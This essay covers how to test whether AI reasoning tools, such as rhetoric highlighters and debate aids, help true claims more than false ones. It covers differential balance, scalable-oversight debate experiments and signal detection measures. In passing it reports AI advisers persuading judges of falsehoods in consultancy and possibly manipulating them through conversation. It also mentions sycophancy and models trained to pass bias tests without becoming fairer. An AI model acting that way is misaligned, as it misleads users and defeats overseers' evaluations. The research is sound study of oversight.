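# Testing whether a reasoning tool helps true claims more than false ones

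## What it means for a reasoning tool to favour true claims

A reasoning tool is software that helps people judge, make or compare arguments and factual claims. Examples include automated fact-checkers, debate aids, argument assistants and programs that mark manipulative language in news articles. Large language models, the AI systems that read and produce text, have made such tools fairly easy to build, but it is harder to know whether a given tool does any good. Users may enjoy it, feel more confident and write more convincing prose, yet be no more likely to believe what is true. Most builders hope their tool will help true claims more than false ones, but that hope must be defined exactly before anyone can test it.

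### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the idea its best-known form in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). Some writers had concluded that facts do not persuade people and that defenders of the truth should turn to stories and emotional appeals. Alexander objected that their opponents can do the same. A public health institute can film a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If both hire good film-makers, Alexander expected the films to be equally convincing whatever the facts. He called such methods, along with violence and rhetoric, symmetric weapons, and argued that anyone who relies on them alone can at best "win by coincidence". He called logical debate asymmetric because it does more for the people who are right, since they can present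 stronger evidence and cite more experts.

Alexander claimed this only for ideal conditions, in which everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and he granted that such conditions may never occur. Even his minimum standards for a productive debate require two people with opposing views to address each other directly and by choice, respect each other, admit that they might be wrong, and stick to one subject, without an audience judging who is winning. Someone skimming a news article with a browser extension switched on meets almost none of these standards. His remark that logic, done right, can prove only true things also needs a qualification, because valid reasoning from a false premise can reach a false conclusion. Much of the asymmetry must therefore come from the evidence available to each side, which a tool that improves the form of arguments may not change.

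In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), Alexander raised a deeper doubt. He asked whether the asymmetry sometimes runs in the wrong direction, so that rational debate on some issues inherently leads people astray. The worry came from his *Book Review* of Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, which describes vital know-how that nobody ever reasoned out. For example, the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon live on a bitter variety of manioc that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the fibre and starch to stand for two more days before baking them. Peoples who have eaten bitter manioc for thousands of years show no evidence of chronic cyanide poisoning. Suppose a sceptic challenges a cook to justify the two-day wait. The cook can appeal only to custom, so the sceptic wins the debate, but skipping the wait slowly poisons the sceptic's family.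 A tool that marks unsupported claims would mark the cook's claim that the wait is necessary, even though it is true.

Davis Kingsley warned more generally, in a post summarised on LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* page, that a method can be asymmetric and still favour the wrong side. Most contests favour somebody. Shouting favours the loud and television advertising favours the rich, and neither advantage has much to do with being right. Kingsley's subtler examples are closer to software. Slow procedures favour people with free time, and rules against displays of emotion favour people who keep their composure. A program that penalises heated language may therefore help calm writers a great deal without particularly helping truthful ones.

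Alexander was writing about weapons, but readers soon applied the distinction to methods of thinking. Dan, of the Center for Applied Rationality, described "asymmetric vs. symmetric tools" as one of his main frameworks. In his view, a rationality technique, unlike a productivity trick, helps people do more of something only where doing more is a good idea. Lukas Finnveden then applied the idea to AI in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He uses the term "asymmetric persuasion" to compare an AI's ability to persuade people of true things with its ability to persuade them of anything, and he wants the first to be high relative to the second.

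A model that becomes twice as persuasive about everything, true or false, has made no progress by this measure. Based on one early evaluation, Finnveden thought that models of the time did seem better at persuading people of truths, but he also gave a reason not to count on it. Developers can measure whether an AI has persuaded someone far more easily than whether it has persuaded them of something true, so a developer who simply optimises for what is easy to measure will get general persuasiveness.

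### Differential balance

Asymmetric persuasion is a property of an AI. The builder of a tool needs to know what changes when people have the tool and what would have happened without it. Differential balance, written B, is the change that a tool makes to the success of true claims minus the change that it makes to the success of false ones:

B = (T₁ − T₀) − (F₁ − F₀)

T₀ and T₁ stand for the success of true claims without and with the tool, and F₀ and F₁ for the success of false claims. The meaning of success depends on who uses the tool. If readers use it, success means belief, and T might be their average confidence, from 0 to 100, in a set of true claims. If advocates (people who argue for a claim) use it, success means persuasion, and T might be the share of an audience that accepts a true claim after reading the case for it.

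A hypothetical writing assistant is designed for advocates. Some argue for true claims and others for false ones, and a hundred people read each essay.

| | Readers who accept the claim, without the assistant | With the assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| False claims | 40 | 45 | +5 |

The assistant helps both kinds of claim, and its balance is 15 − 5 = +10. Rearranging the formula gives another way to read the same number:

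B = (T₁ − F₁) − (T₀ − F₀)

Each bracket now holds the lead of true claims over false ones. When success means persuasion, this lead is the truth advantage, or how much more arguing for a true claim persuades than arguing for a false one. The lead was 10 readers without the assistant and is 20 with it, and B is the amount by which the tool widens it. B can therefore be zero when true claims already have a comfortable lead, because the tool has added nothing to it, and positive when false claims lead both with and without the tool.

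A tool with a positive balance can still do harm. In the example, five more readers in every hundred now believe each false claim, and a builder who cares mainly about preventing deception might reasonably refuse to ship the assistant. B also doesn't reflect who adopts the assistant. If four deceivers use it for every honest writer, their four essays convince 20 more readers in total while the honest essay convinces 15 more, so the number of people misled grows faster than the number put right. The comparison also depends on the scale. If acceptance of a true claim rises from 50% to 60% and acceptance of a false one from 2% to 6%, the balance is +6 percentage points, but acceptance of the false claim has tripled while acceptance of the true one has grown by a fifth. It seems wise to choose a scale before seeing any results.

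A tool for readers that makes them doubt everything will reduce their belief in false claims. If it reduces their confidence in true claims by the same amount, B is zero, but a builder who measures only belief in false claims will think the tool works.

### The rhetoric highlighter

The "rhetoric highlighter" proposed in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) shows both uses. It is an AI layer that would run wherever people read or write and mark passages that persuade by misleading. Its targets include logical fallacies, loaded language, insinuation, selective quotation, misused statistics and citations that do not support the sentence they are attached to. The tool would first break a text into its explicit and implied claims, then fetch the relevant passages from the works the text cites. Classifiers would look for each type of problem. A last stage would weigh how serious each problem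 is and choose which to show, using subtle underlining and one-line explanations, so that readers are not overwhelmed.

Parts of this exist. *Skeptik* (2025) presents a framework for finding flawed reasoning and fallacies in journalism. Arizona State University's *When facts aren't enough* describes the prototype, which might underline a vague statement in purple and a straw man in red. A sidebar gives explanations, and readers can chat with an AI model to learn more. The university says this fills a gap in fact-checking, which can verify a claim but often misses the rhetorical tricks that make falsehoods seem reasonable.

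Sleights of hand also make true claims seem reasonable. If Alexander is right that rhetoric is a symmetric weapon, then true and false articles contain about as much of it, and a highlighter will flag both about equally. The highlighter's balance can still be positive if readers discount the rhetoric on both sides and then weigh the evidence, which should be stronger on the true side. But readers who merely count the underlined sentences and trust the article with fewer will favour whichever author writes more soberly, which is Kingsley's problem again.

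The design also has a "write mode", which runs the same system on an author's draft to find probable faults before anyone else sees it, much as a linter checks code. Forethought intend it to help authors tighten their reasoning and avoid accidental misrepresentation. But an author who wants to mislead readers can paste in a draft that argues for something false, see which sentences a reader's highlighter would flag, and rewrite them until no flags remain. Readers may then take the absence of flags as a sign of honesty, even though the claim is still false.

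How much this helps a deceiver depends on what the flags are about. An author can remove loaded adjectives without weakening the argument, whether the claim is true or false. But if a false claim rests on a misquoted study, correcting the quotation takes away its support. A write mode that mostly flags tone would thus tend towards a balance of zero or worse, while one that mostly checks citations has a fair chance of a positive one. Alexander recalls that tobacco companies paid for accurate research into causes of disease other than smoking, to draw attention away from cigarettes. Even a citation checker would find nothing wrong with an article built from that research.

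Even so, cost gives a builder some reason to start with authors. Forethought give the example of someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each page. If the tool makes five calls to a model per sentence and each call uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), an hour's reading takes three million tokens. At late 2025 prices, that cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds, too much for most people to leave the tool running. An author needs to check a text only once for all its readers, and a plugin for authors is among the first products that Forethought suggest. So the version that deceivers could use most directly may well be among the first to appear. *The good, the bad and the ugly*, Forethought's overview of how AI may affect what people believe, includes a category for malicious actors who use AI to disrupt other people's understanding, though the design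 sketches deliberately cover only the positive possibilities.

### Ground truth and matched claims

None of the quantities in B can be measured until someone has sorted the claims into true and false. The ground truth is the independently established answer against which a test is scored. Independence matters because if builders sort the claims by their own opinions, a tool that shares those opinions will score well. In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden credit part of the success of AI coding agents to good access to ground truth, since a program either works or fails. Forecasts are nearly as easy to score, at least over short periods, because events settle them. Conceptual work is much harder to score because it is difficult to tell whether a clarification has clarified anything or is only satisfying to read. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden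 fear that without such a check, powerful tools will steer people's thinking away from the truth and nobody will notice.

A builder of the highlighter has to distinguish between ground truth about whether a sentence misrepresents the study it cites and ground truth about whether the article's main claim is true. A highlighter could place every flag correctly and still have a balance of zero, if articles with true and false main claims misrepresent studies equally often. Flagging accuracy is therefore useful, but it can't replace B as a measure.

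Questions with an undisputed answer are the easiest to score, but they may be the least representative. Alexander complained that people treat the rare dispute in which one side is obviously right, such as the one over vaccines, as the model for all human disagreement. Testing a tool only on such disputes shows little about how it handles the contested questions on which people would most want help. For a related product that tracks the reliability of public figures, Forethought suggest letting users name the sources they trust in controversial domains. That may be sensible product design, but if a test were scored this way, each user would set their own standard of truth, and two users with opposite beliefs could both find that the tool favours true claims.

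The test must also use matched claims, which are true and false claims chosen to be alike in topic, difficulty, familiarity and prior plausibility. Without matching, a builder might compare true claims about chemistry with false ones about immigration and mistake a difference between subjects for an effect of truth. Prior plausibility also limits how much the tool can raise readers' confidence. If readers already have 95 per cent confidence in the true claims and 40 per cent in the false ones, the tool can add at most 5 percentage points to the first group and 60 to the second.

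### Four ways to test

Builders can run the tool on matched true and false claims and compare how much it helps each. They can also give people the tool and measure their discernment (how well they tell true claims from false ones) separately from their response bias (a general tendency to accept or reject whatever they read). Another option is to recruit motivated deceivers, people or AIs rewarded for getting others to believe something false, and see whether the tool's users still resist being deceived. Finally, builders can model how deceivers would adapt their methods once they know the tool is in use.

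Supporters of these tests disagree about how much testing is needed and which results to trust. Some expect AI argument to favour the truth without special design, because a capable advocate has more to work with when a claim is true. If they are right, even an ordinary persuasive assistant should help true claims more than false ones, and its builders mainly have to avoid undoing that advantage. Others think a capable advocate can make almost anything sound right, in which case builders would have to design each tool to favour the truth and then check that it does. The second dispute is about predictive validity, or how well results obtained before release predict a tool's effect in real use. Volunteers in a trial read what the experimenter gives them, about claims already sorted into true and false. Outside the trial, people skim, choose their own sources and switch off tools that annoy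 them, and those trying to fool them can download the tool too.

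## The case for testing on matched true and false claims

The most direct way to find a tool's differential balance is to measure the four numbers that define it. A builder gathers matched true and false claims, has advocates argue for them with and without the tool, and records how much each argument convinces people.

The test can also be cheap, since AI models can play both the advocates and the audience. A builder can repeat it whenever a prompt or the underlying model changes. Experiments with people cost far more. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied whether AI assistance helped people judge an AI's answers to 48 difficult questions. They paid 106 freelancers at least $840 each, or about $89,000 in all, for a single experiment.

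Much of the method comes from scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One proposal is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, decides between them. The judge is in much the same position as the user of a reasoning tool.

### Choosing the claims

Any question with one right answer and one wrong answer supplies a pair of claims on the same topic. The hard part is making the wrong answer plausible. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) used the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write wrong answers to 100 grade-school mathematics problems. The instructions asked for conceptual mistakes, such as confusing "more" with "less", because an advocate with a calculator would be unlikely to make a mistake in addition. The model had to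 draft at least three wrong solutions to each problem, discard any with an absurd result, such as a negative height, and edit the best one until its style didn't reveal that it was wrong. Otherwise a judge might identify the wrong answer by its formatting without weighing the arguments.

Claims from public life need more screening. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) started with statements about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to screen the statements for six properties. For instance, the false version had to be plausible, reliable sources had to settle the matter, and the answer could not depend heavily on the date. They then narrowed the set by hand to 121 claims.

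Even a published answer key may contain errors. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, rewritten in June 2026, describes tests of AI debate on programming, logic and mathematics problems. They dropped three datasets because machine-generated labels were often wrong. A pair with its labels reversed counts against the tool by as much as it should count in favour, so if a fraction e of the pairs is mislabelled at random, the measured balance is (1 − 2e) times the real one. With one pair in ten reversed, a balance of +10 appears as +8. Elasky and colleagues also dropped several problem sets that their models could already solve almost perfectly, because these left almost no room for a tool to improve the score.

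Two claims on the same topic may still differ in how believable they seem before anyone uses the tool. A builder can ask a separate group to rate each claim without the tool, then pair claims with similar ratings. If the two claims are rival answers to one question, the builder can look for questions on which unaided people split about evenly. Recchia and colleagues came close to an even split in an earlier experiment, which asked non-specialists about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Their unaided answers were right 55% of the time. But people rarely hold strong opinions about Lojban, so a tool that does well on questions like these might still fail when readers have already made up their minds.

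### Assigning advocates and adding a no-tool condition

The advocates should differ only in the side they take. If they are AIs, the builder runs them on the same model, gives them the same sources and word limit, and tells each one to make the best case for its side whether or not it believes the claim. If the tool is for advocates, each side argues once with it and once without. If the tool is for readers, the arguments stay the same and only the readers' access to the tool changes.

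Many debate experiments have had no condition without a tool. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Debate usually does better, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that this amounts to finding that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

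A builder needs to know whether people would have done just as well without help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included judges who answered without the AI. According to *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*, which reports similar results of its own, that study found that debate did slightly better than consultancy but beat the unaided judge for only one of four judge models. A builder who compared debate only with consultancy would have thought it much more helpful than it was.

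The unaided judge can also be too weak a comparison, because a judge who reads a debate may learn facts from it that a judge working alone never sees. If a tool quotes scientific papers and the comparison group has no papers, any improvement may come from the papers rather than the tool's analysis. A sensible test would add a group that gets the sources without the tool.

### Scoring with the agent score difference

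Judges can report a probability for each answer, which carries more information than a bare verdict. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues build their measure, the agent score difference or ASD, from these probabilities. The agent is the AI that argues, and its score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the answer it argued for:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

In their example, the judge believes an agent arguing for the true answer with probability 0.8 and one arguing for the false answer with probability 0.6. The ASD is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about −0.22 + 0.51 = 0.29. A positive ASD means that an agent trying to persuade the judge does better by arguing for the truth.

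The two probabilities add up to 1.4 because they come from separate runs. In one run, the agent argues for the true answer and the judge becomes 80% sure of it. In the other, the agent argues for the false answer and the judge becomes 60% sure of that, leaving 40% for the true answer. A persuasive enough agent could bring both probabilities close to one. They must add up to one only if the judge sees the same thing in both runs, as when identical debaters argue both sides at the same time.

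Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use an imaginary arrangement called OpenTrust to explain why they don't just measure the judge's accuracy. In OpenTrust, the agent chooses which answer to argue for, and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose on a sample of the mathematics problems, it chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything it said would therefore be more than 90% accurate, and OpenTrust would beat most serious methods despite having no safeguards. Its ASD, however, is log 1 − log 1 = 0, because the judge gives probability 1 to the true answer if the agent argues for it, and probability 1 to the false answer if the agent argues for that.

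Something similar can happen in real data. Elasky and colleagues describe a judge who always agrees with an adviser that is right 60.8% of the time, and so scores 60.8% on accuracy without exercising any judgement. If users trust an assistant completely, its builder will get good accuracy figures as long as the assistant is honest, but those figures won't show what happens when someone tells it to argue for a falsehood.

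A tool's balance is the change it makes to the ASD, calculated by subtracting the ASD without the tool from the ASD with it. Suppose that judges working alone give the true answer a probability of 0.6 and the false answer 0.4. Their ASD is log(0.6) − log(0.4), or about 0.41. If they then use a tool that produces the 0.8 and 0.6 of the earlier example, their ASD falls to 0.29. The true answer still has an advantage, but the tool has reduced it, so the tool's balance is −0.12.

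The logarithm also makes the ASD depend on the ratio of the two probabilities. Probabilities of 0.08 and 0.06 give the same 0.29 as 0.8 and 0.6, although the gap between them is a tenth as large. A probability of zero gives an infinite score. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore used a version with squared errors, known as Brier scoring, for their pilot experiment. Their formula simplifies to 2 × [p(true) − p(false)], which runs from −2 to +2. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 score 0.4 on this scale.

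The pilot used the 100 mathematics problems. Its only judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents were stronger models, and some had a calculator that the judge lacked.

| What the judge had | ASD (Brier scale) | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 1.24 | |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 | −0.01 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | −0.95 to −0.87 |
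| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | +0.13 to +0.19 |

Debate helped the judge most, but the improvement was modest. Working alone, the judge gave the true answer an average probability of about 0.81, and the best version of debate raised this to about 0.86. Consultancy, in which the judge questions an adviser, hurt the judge far more than debate helped. It removed most of the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas reading a single argument made little difference. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation itself lets an adviser manipulate the judge, which should worry anyone building a chat assistant. However, the advisers in consultancy also worked from differently worded instructions, which may account for part of the gap.

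The agents in this experiment argued for false answers only because a prompt told them to, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say that their results depend on current models being able to simulate dishonest behaviour reasonably well. If a model trained to be truthful argues weakly for a falsehood, the test will exaggerate the truth's advantage, which is one reason to test with people who have a real incentive to deceive. Sudhir and colleagues also warn that a method may work only on questions with known answers. They suggest that future tests look at the worst scores as well as the average, because a tool that usually favours the truth may still fail badly on a few very important claims.

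### Why the balance needs so many claims

The balance takes more data to measure than either effect alone because it is the difference between the two. Suppose a builder collects N yes-or-no judgements with a standard deviation of σ. If all of them are about true claims, half with the tool and half without, the estimated effect has a variance of 4σ²/N. To estimate the balance, the builder must split the same N judgements among four groups: true and false claims, each with and without the tool. Each group's average then has a variance of 4σ²/N, so the estimated balance has a variance of 16σ²/N. Measuring the balance with the same precision therefore takes four times as many judgements.

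If about half of readers accept a typical claim, a builder needs roughly 780 judgements for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect on true claims at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a balance of 10 points takes about 3,100 judgements, and a balance of 5 points takes about 12,500, because halving a difference quadruples the data needed to detect it. These sample sizes are a strong argument for using AI judges, at least in the early rounds.

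Elasky and colleagues show how much a larger set of problems can narrow the confidence interval. On about 120 logic puzzles, one pair of models judged 10.8 percentage points more accurately with debate than with a single adviser (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 17.5). For another pair, on nearly 1,000 programming problems, the advantage was 7.6 points (5.2 to 9.7). With about eight times as many problems, the interval was a little over a third as wide.

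These calculations assume that judgements are independent, but 3,000 judgements about 20 claims are not. A tool might do well on a claim about vaccines because a good source is easy to find, and badly on one about wages because the statistics are ambiguous. If its balance has a standard deviation of 20 points across pairs of claims, an estimate from 20 pairs will have a standard error of at least 20/√20, or about 4.5 points, however many people take part. With 100 pairs, that minimum falls to 2 points.

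The main experiment in Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), the conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, suggests that confidence in the correct answer can vary more between questions than between people. A statistical model estimated that the variation between questions was nearly three times as large (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 in log-odds). So a builder with money left over should usually spend it on adding claims before adding readers. It also helps to use every claim in both conditions, with different readers, so that the claim's difficulty cancels out. The builder should draw the claims at random from a defined pool, such as everything a fact-checking organisation reviewed in a year, because claims chosen by hand may be the ones the tool handles best.

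### Tests with human judges

Rahman and colleagues tested AI debate on people with firm opinions about the pandemic. They picked 68 judges from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In each session, a judge marked a claim true or false, spent about 11 minutes examining it with the AI's help, then answered again. In debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. In consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. The experiment produced 448 usable sessions of each kind.

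Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Judges who abandon the false answer must adopt the true one, so support for the truth rose by 6.9 points and support for the falsehood fell by the same amount, for a balance of +13.8. After consultancy, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy is probably closer to how people use a persuasive assistant, and sorting its sessions by whether the adviser was right gives all four numbers in the balance.

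| The adviser argued for | Sessions | Judges on its side before | Judges on its side after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% | +22.0 |
| The false answer | 230 | 39.1% | 62.6% | +23.5 |

GPT-4o persuaded more than a fifth of the judges whichever side it took, and its balance was 22.0 − 23.5 = −1.5 points. The 95% margin of error is about 7 points on each change and about 10 on the balance, and it would be wider if it accounted for people who judged several claims. GPT-4o was clearly persuasive, but these data don't show whether it was more persuasive when it was right.

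The judges' first answers serve as the no-tool condition here, so the judges might have improved just by thinking for longer or reading the sources that the AIs cited. Consultancy sessions offered similar sources and produced no gain, which counts against this explanation, though a misleading adviser may have cancelled out any gain from the sources or extra thought. Debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points each. Its lead over consultancy looked much larger among mainstream judges (15.2 points, against 4.7 among sceptics), mostly because consultancy had misled the mainstream judges. But this gap is also a difference between two effects, and its test gave p = 0.13, so it may be due to chance.

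Rahman and colleagues also used AI judges on the COVID-19 claims and on a set of claims about climate change. After debates on COVID-19, GPT-4o judged correctly 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the human figure. But AI and human judges often disagreed about the same claim. Their verdicts matched in 67.9% of cases after debate and in only 52.2% after consultancy, barely better than chance. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which compares human and AI judges on more than 600 debate speeches, also finds substantial differences in their overall behaviour. AI judges therefore seem good enough for discarding weak versions of a tool, but a builder should confirm the final result with people.

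In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, the AI gave its own answer to each question instead of arguing for an assigned side. It was right three times out of four, and participants knew the AI was usually but not always correct. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

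People who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%. The researchers' preplanned test found no reliable benefit, and the AI alone was right 75% of the time, more often than either group. But when the AI's own answer was wrong, those who had read both arguments did better (p < 0.001). The AI was wrong on only one question in four, so even a large gain on those questions could easily be missed in the average. A 16-point gain there adds only 4 points overall.

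That makes a good case for reporting results separately for true and false claims, but the finding is tentative. The researchers had not planned the comparison. They had planned to test whether the arguments widened the gap between how far people moved towards right and wrong AI answers, and they found no significant effect. In 20 of the 72 conversations where people answered correctly despite the AI's wrong initial answer, the chatbot had switched to the right answer.

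For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues replaced the opposing arguments with a list of AI-written questions to guide people's research. All 106 participants saw the AI's answer and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. The experiment had a 90% chance of detecting a gain of about 8 points, so it could have missed a smaller one. But the list doesn't seem to have been very good. For the problems the AI had answered wrongly, specialists thought only 39% of its suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In both groups, online research left people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong.

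Newer models show a pattern like the one in the preliminary experiment. Elasky and colleagues had one AI propose a solution and another, the critic, decide whether to agree with it. This arrangement beat a single adviser in five of eight combinations of models and subjects. Nearly all the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions, while they accepted correct ones about as often as before. The weakest judges did not benefit, apparently because they summarised the arguments without checking them.

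Pairing each true claim with a false one also leaves out disputes in which both sides are wrong. In other experiments, Elasky and Nakasako had two debaters each propose their own answer. When both answers were wrong, the judge reached the correct verdict 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after consultancy. The judge seems to have assumed that one debater must be right after watching two confident opponents answer each other's objections. A builder can find this fault by including some questions with two false answers and letting the judge reject both.

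### Flip tests

Matching can also reveal bias where nobody knows the right answer. Forethought propose "flip tests", which present an AI with two scenarios that are identical except for who holds which position. For example, a tester could take an article criticising an AI company's safety record and change only the company's name. If a rhetoric highlighter flags more sentences when the target is the company that built its underlying model, something other than the rhetoric is influencing it. Testers can also swap ideologies or clients. To check for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, they can reverse which answer would flatter the user.

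Flip tests need no ground truth, because the right assessment of the article, whatever it is, should normally be the same for both companies. This makes them useful for the political and moral disputes that a test on true and false claims has to leave out. However, they cannot show whether a tool helps true claims more than false ones. A highlighter that flagged sentences at random would pass on average, and so would one that misled supporters of every party equally.

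Some swaps also change the evidence. A statement that a product is safe deserves more suspicion when it comes from the manufacturer than when it comes from an independent laboratory, so a tool that treats the two differently may be reasoning well. Testers should swap names only where the change gives a careful reader no new reason to believe or doubt the claim. Forethought also suggests varying the evaluation methods from time to time, since developers who know which swaps to expect can train a model to pass them without making it fairer.

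## The case for measuring how well users tell true from false

A matched-claims test measures how much a tool helps each side of a dispute. If the tool is for readers, its builder also needs to know why their beliefs changed. Readers who reject more falsehoods may have gained discernment, or they may have developed a response bias that makes them doubt true claims as well. The agent score difference can't separate these explanations because it is based on scores for an AI's arguments, not a person's judgement. The methods that can separate them come mainly from psychologists who study misinformation. These psychologists had been testing warnings, games and media-literacy lessons for years before AI reasoning tools became common.

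### Why the test needs true claims

Many of these psychologists asked people to rate only false headlines, and counted any fall in belief as a success. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, object that this treats disbelief in true news as harmless. Someone who rejects a true report that a vaccine works often ends up with the false belief that it doesn't. Testing only false headlines also makes people who distrust all news look discerning, because they reject most of the headlines, and makes people who share everything look unusually drawn to false news. A tool that made people distrust news in general would pass such a test, even though some disinformation campaigns may aim to spread that distrust.

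Guay and colleagues plot each intervention by its effect on belief in true claims and its effect on belief in false ones, which gives four quadrants.

| Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | Judged on false claims alone | Judged on discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Helpful | Helpful |
| Falls | Falls | Helpful | Helpful only if belief in false claims falls more |
| Rises | Rises | Harmful | Helpful only if belief in true claims rises more |
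| Falls | Rises | Harmful | Harmful |

To measure discernment, the builder gives the tool to some participants and not to others, shows everyone a mix of true and false claims, and fits a regression to the individual ratings:

rating = a + b₁ × true + b₂ × tool + b₃ × (true × tool)

"True" is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and "tool" is 1 for a participant who has the tool and 0 for one who doesn't. The tool changes the average rating of false claims by b₂ and that of true claims by b₂ + b₃. We are interested in the difference between these changes, b₃, which statisticians call a difference-in-differences. It equals the differential balance B when success means belief.

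Suppose readers without the tool accept 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and readers with it accept 68% and 28%. Then b₂ is 28 − 40 = −12 percentage points, and b₃ is (68 − 28) − (70 − 40) = +10 percentage points.

Two tools can have the same b₃ even if one makes people more trusting and the other makes them more suspicious. Guay and colleagues therefore recommend testing b₃ first, then reporting the effects on true and false claims separately. They also note that b₃ weights both kinds of claim equally, as if believing one more falsehood did as much harm as believing one more truth did good. Researchers who disagree can choose other weights, but they should commit to them before collecting data.

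### When most claims are true

The weights matter because people meet far more true claims than false ones. Suppose someone reads 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and a tool lowers their acceptance of everything by 10 percentage points. The reader loses 95 true beliefs and avoids 5 false ones. The tool is defensible only if a false belief does at least 19 times as much harm as a missing true one. That may be true for claims about drug doses, but it is hard to believe about news in general. An experiment with equal numbers of true and false claims would hide the problem, because readers would lose only as many true beliefs as the false ones they avoided.

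Even a tool with a positive balance can fail this test. The tool in the regression example lowered acceptance of true claims by 2 points and of false ones by 12. Over the same 1,000 claims, the reader loses 19 true beliefs and avoids 6 false ones. If both count equally, the tool breaks even only when one claim in seven is false. Builders should estimate the share of false claims their own users encounter, because it depends on the product. A highlighter that runs on every page will process mostly true sentences, but people may consult a fact-checker mainly when something already looks suspicious.

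Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found that common remedies for misinformation lower belief in true claims. They recruited 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Everyone outside the control group saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. Participants then rated the accuracy of two false statements and three true ones on a 4-point scale.

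Among Americans, news coverage that didn't put the problem of misinformation in context lowered ratings of the false statements by 0.14 points and of the true ones by 0.13, so the benefit and harm almost cancelled out. Fact-checks that named the source of a false claim lowered the ratings by 0.35 and 0.11, and were the only remedy that improved Americans' discernment. No remedy improved it in Poland, where news coverage without context made it worse. Few effects in Hong Kong were statistically significant. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the Americans again a week later, both the benefits and the harms had disappeared. Five statements are too few to compare the remedies precisely, but the results show that people can come to believe fewer true statements as well as fewer false ones.

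### Separating skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory gives a more exact way to separate discernment from response bias. As Stafford recounts in *Helping people spot misinformation*, it grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or static. An operator who reported every blip would catch every aircraft but would also raise a false alarm whenever the blip was static.

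For claims, the hit rate H is the share of true claims that a reader accepts, and the false alarm rate F is the share of false claims that the reader accepts. The theory assumes that each claim seems true to some degree and that this impression varies from claim to claim along a bell curve. True claims have their own curve, which usually lies somewhat higher than the curve for false claims but overlaps with it. The reader accepts every claim above some threshold. Discernment is the distance between the curves, and response bias depends on where the reader puts the threshold:

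d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the reader can't tell true from false. A positive c means the reader leans towards rejecting claims, and a negative c means they lean towards accepting them.

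Consider a tool that lowers acceptance of both true and false claims by 10 points.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 70% | 40% | 0.524 | −0.253 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| With the tool | 60% | 30% | 0.253 | −0.524 | 0.78 | +0.14 |

Readers now believe a quarter fewer of the false claims, but d′ hasn't changed, so they are no better at telling true claims from false ones. They have only moved from slightly trusting to slightly suspicious.

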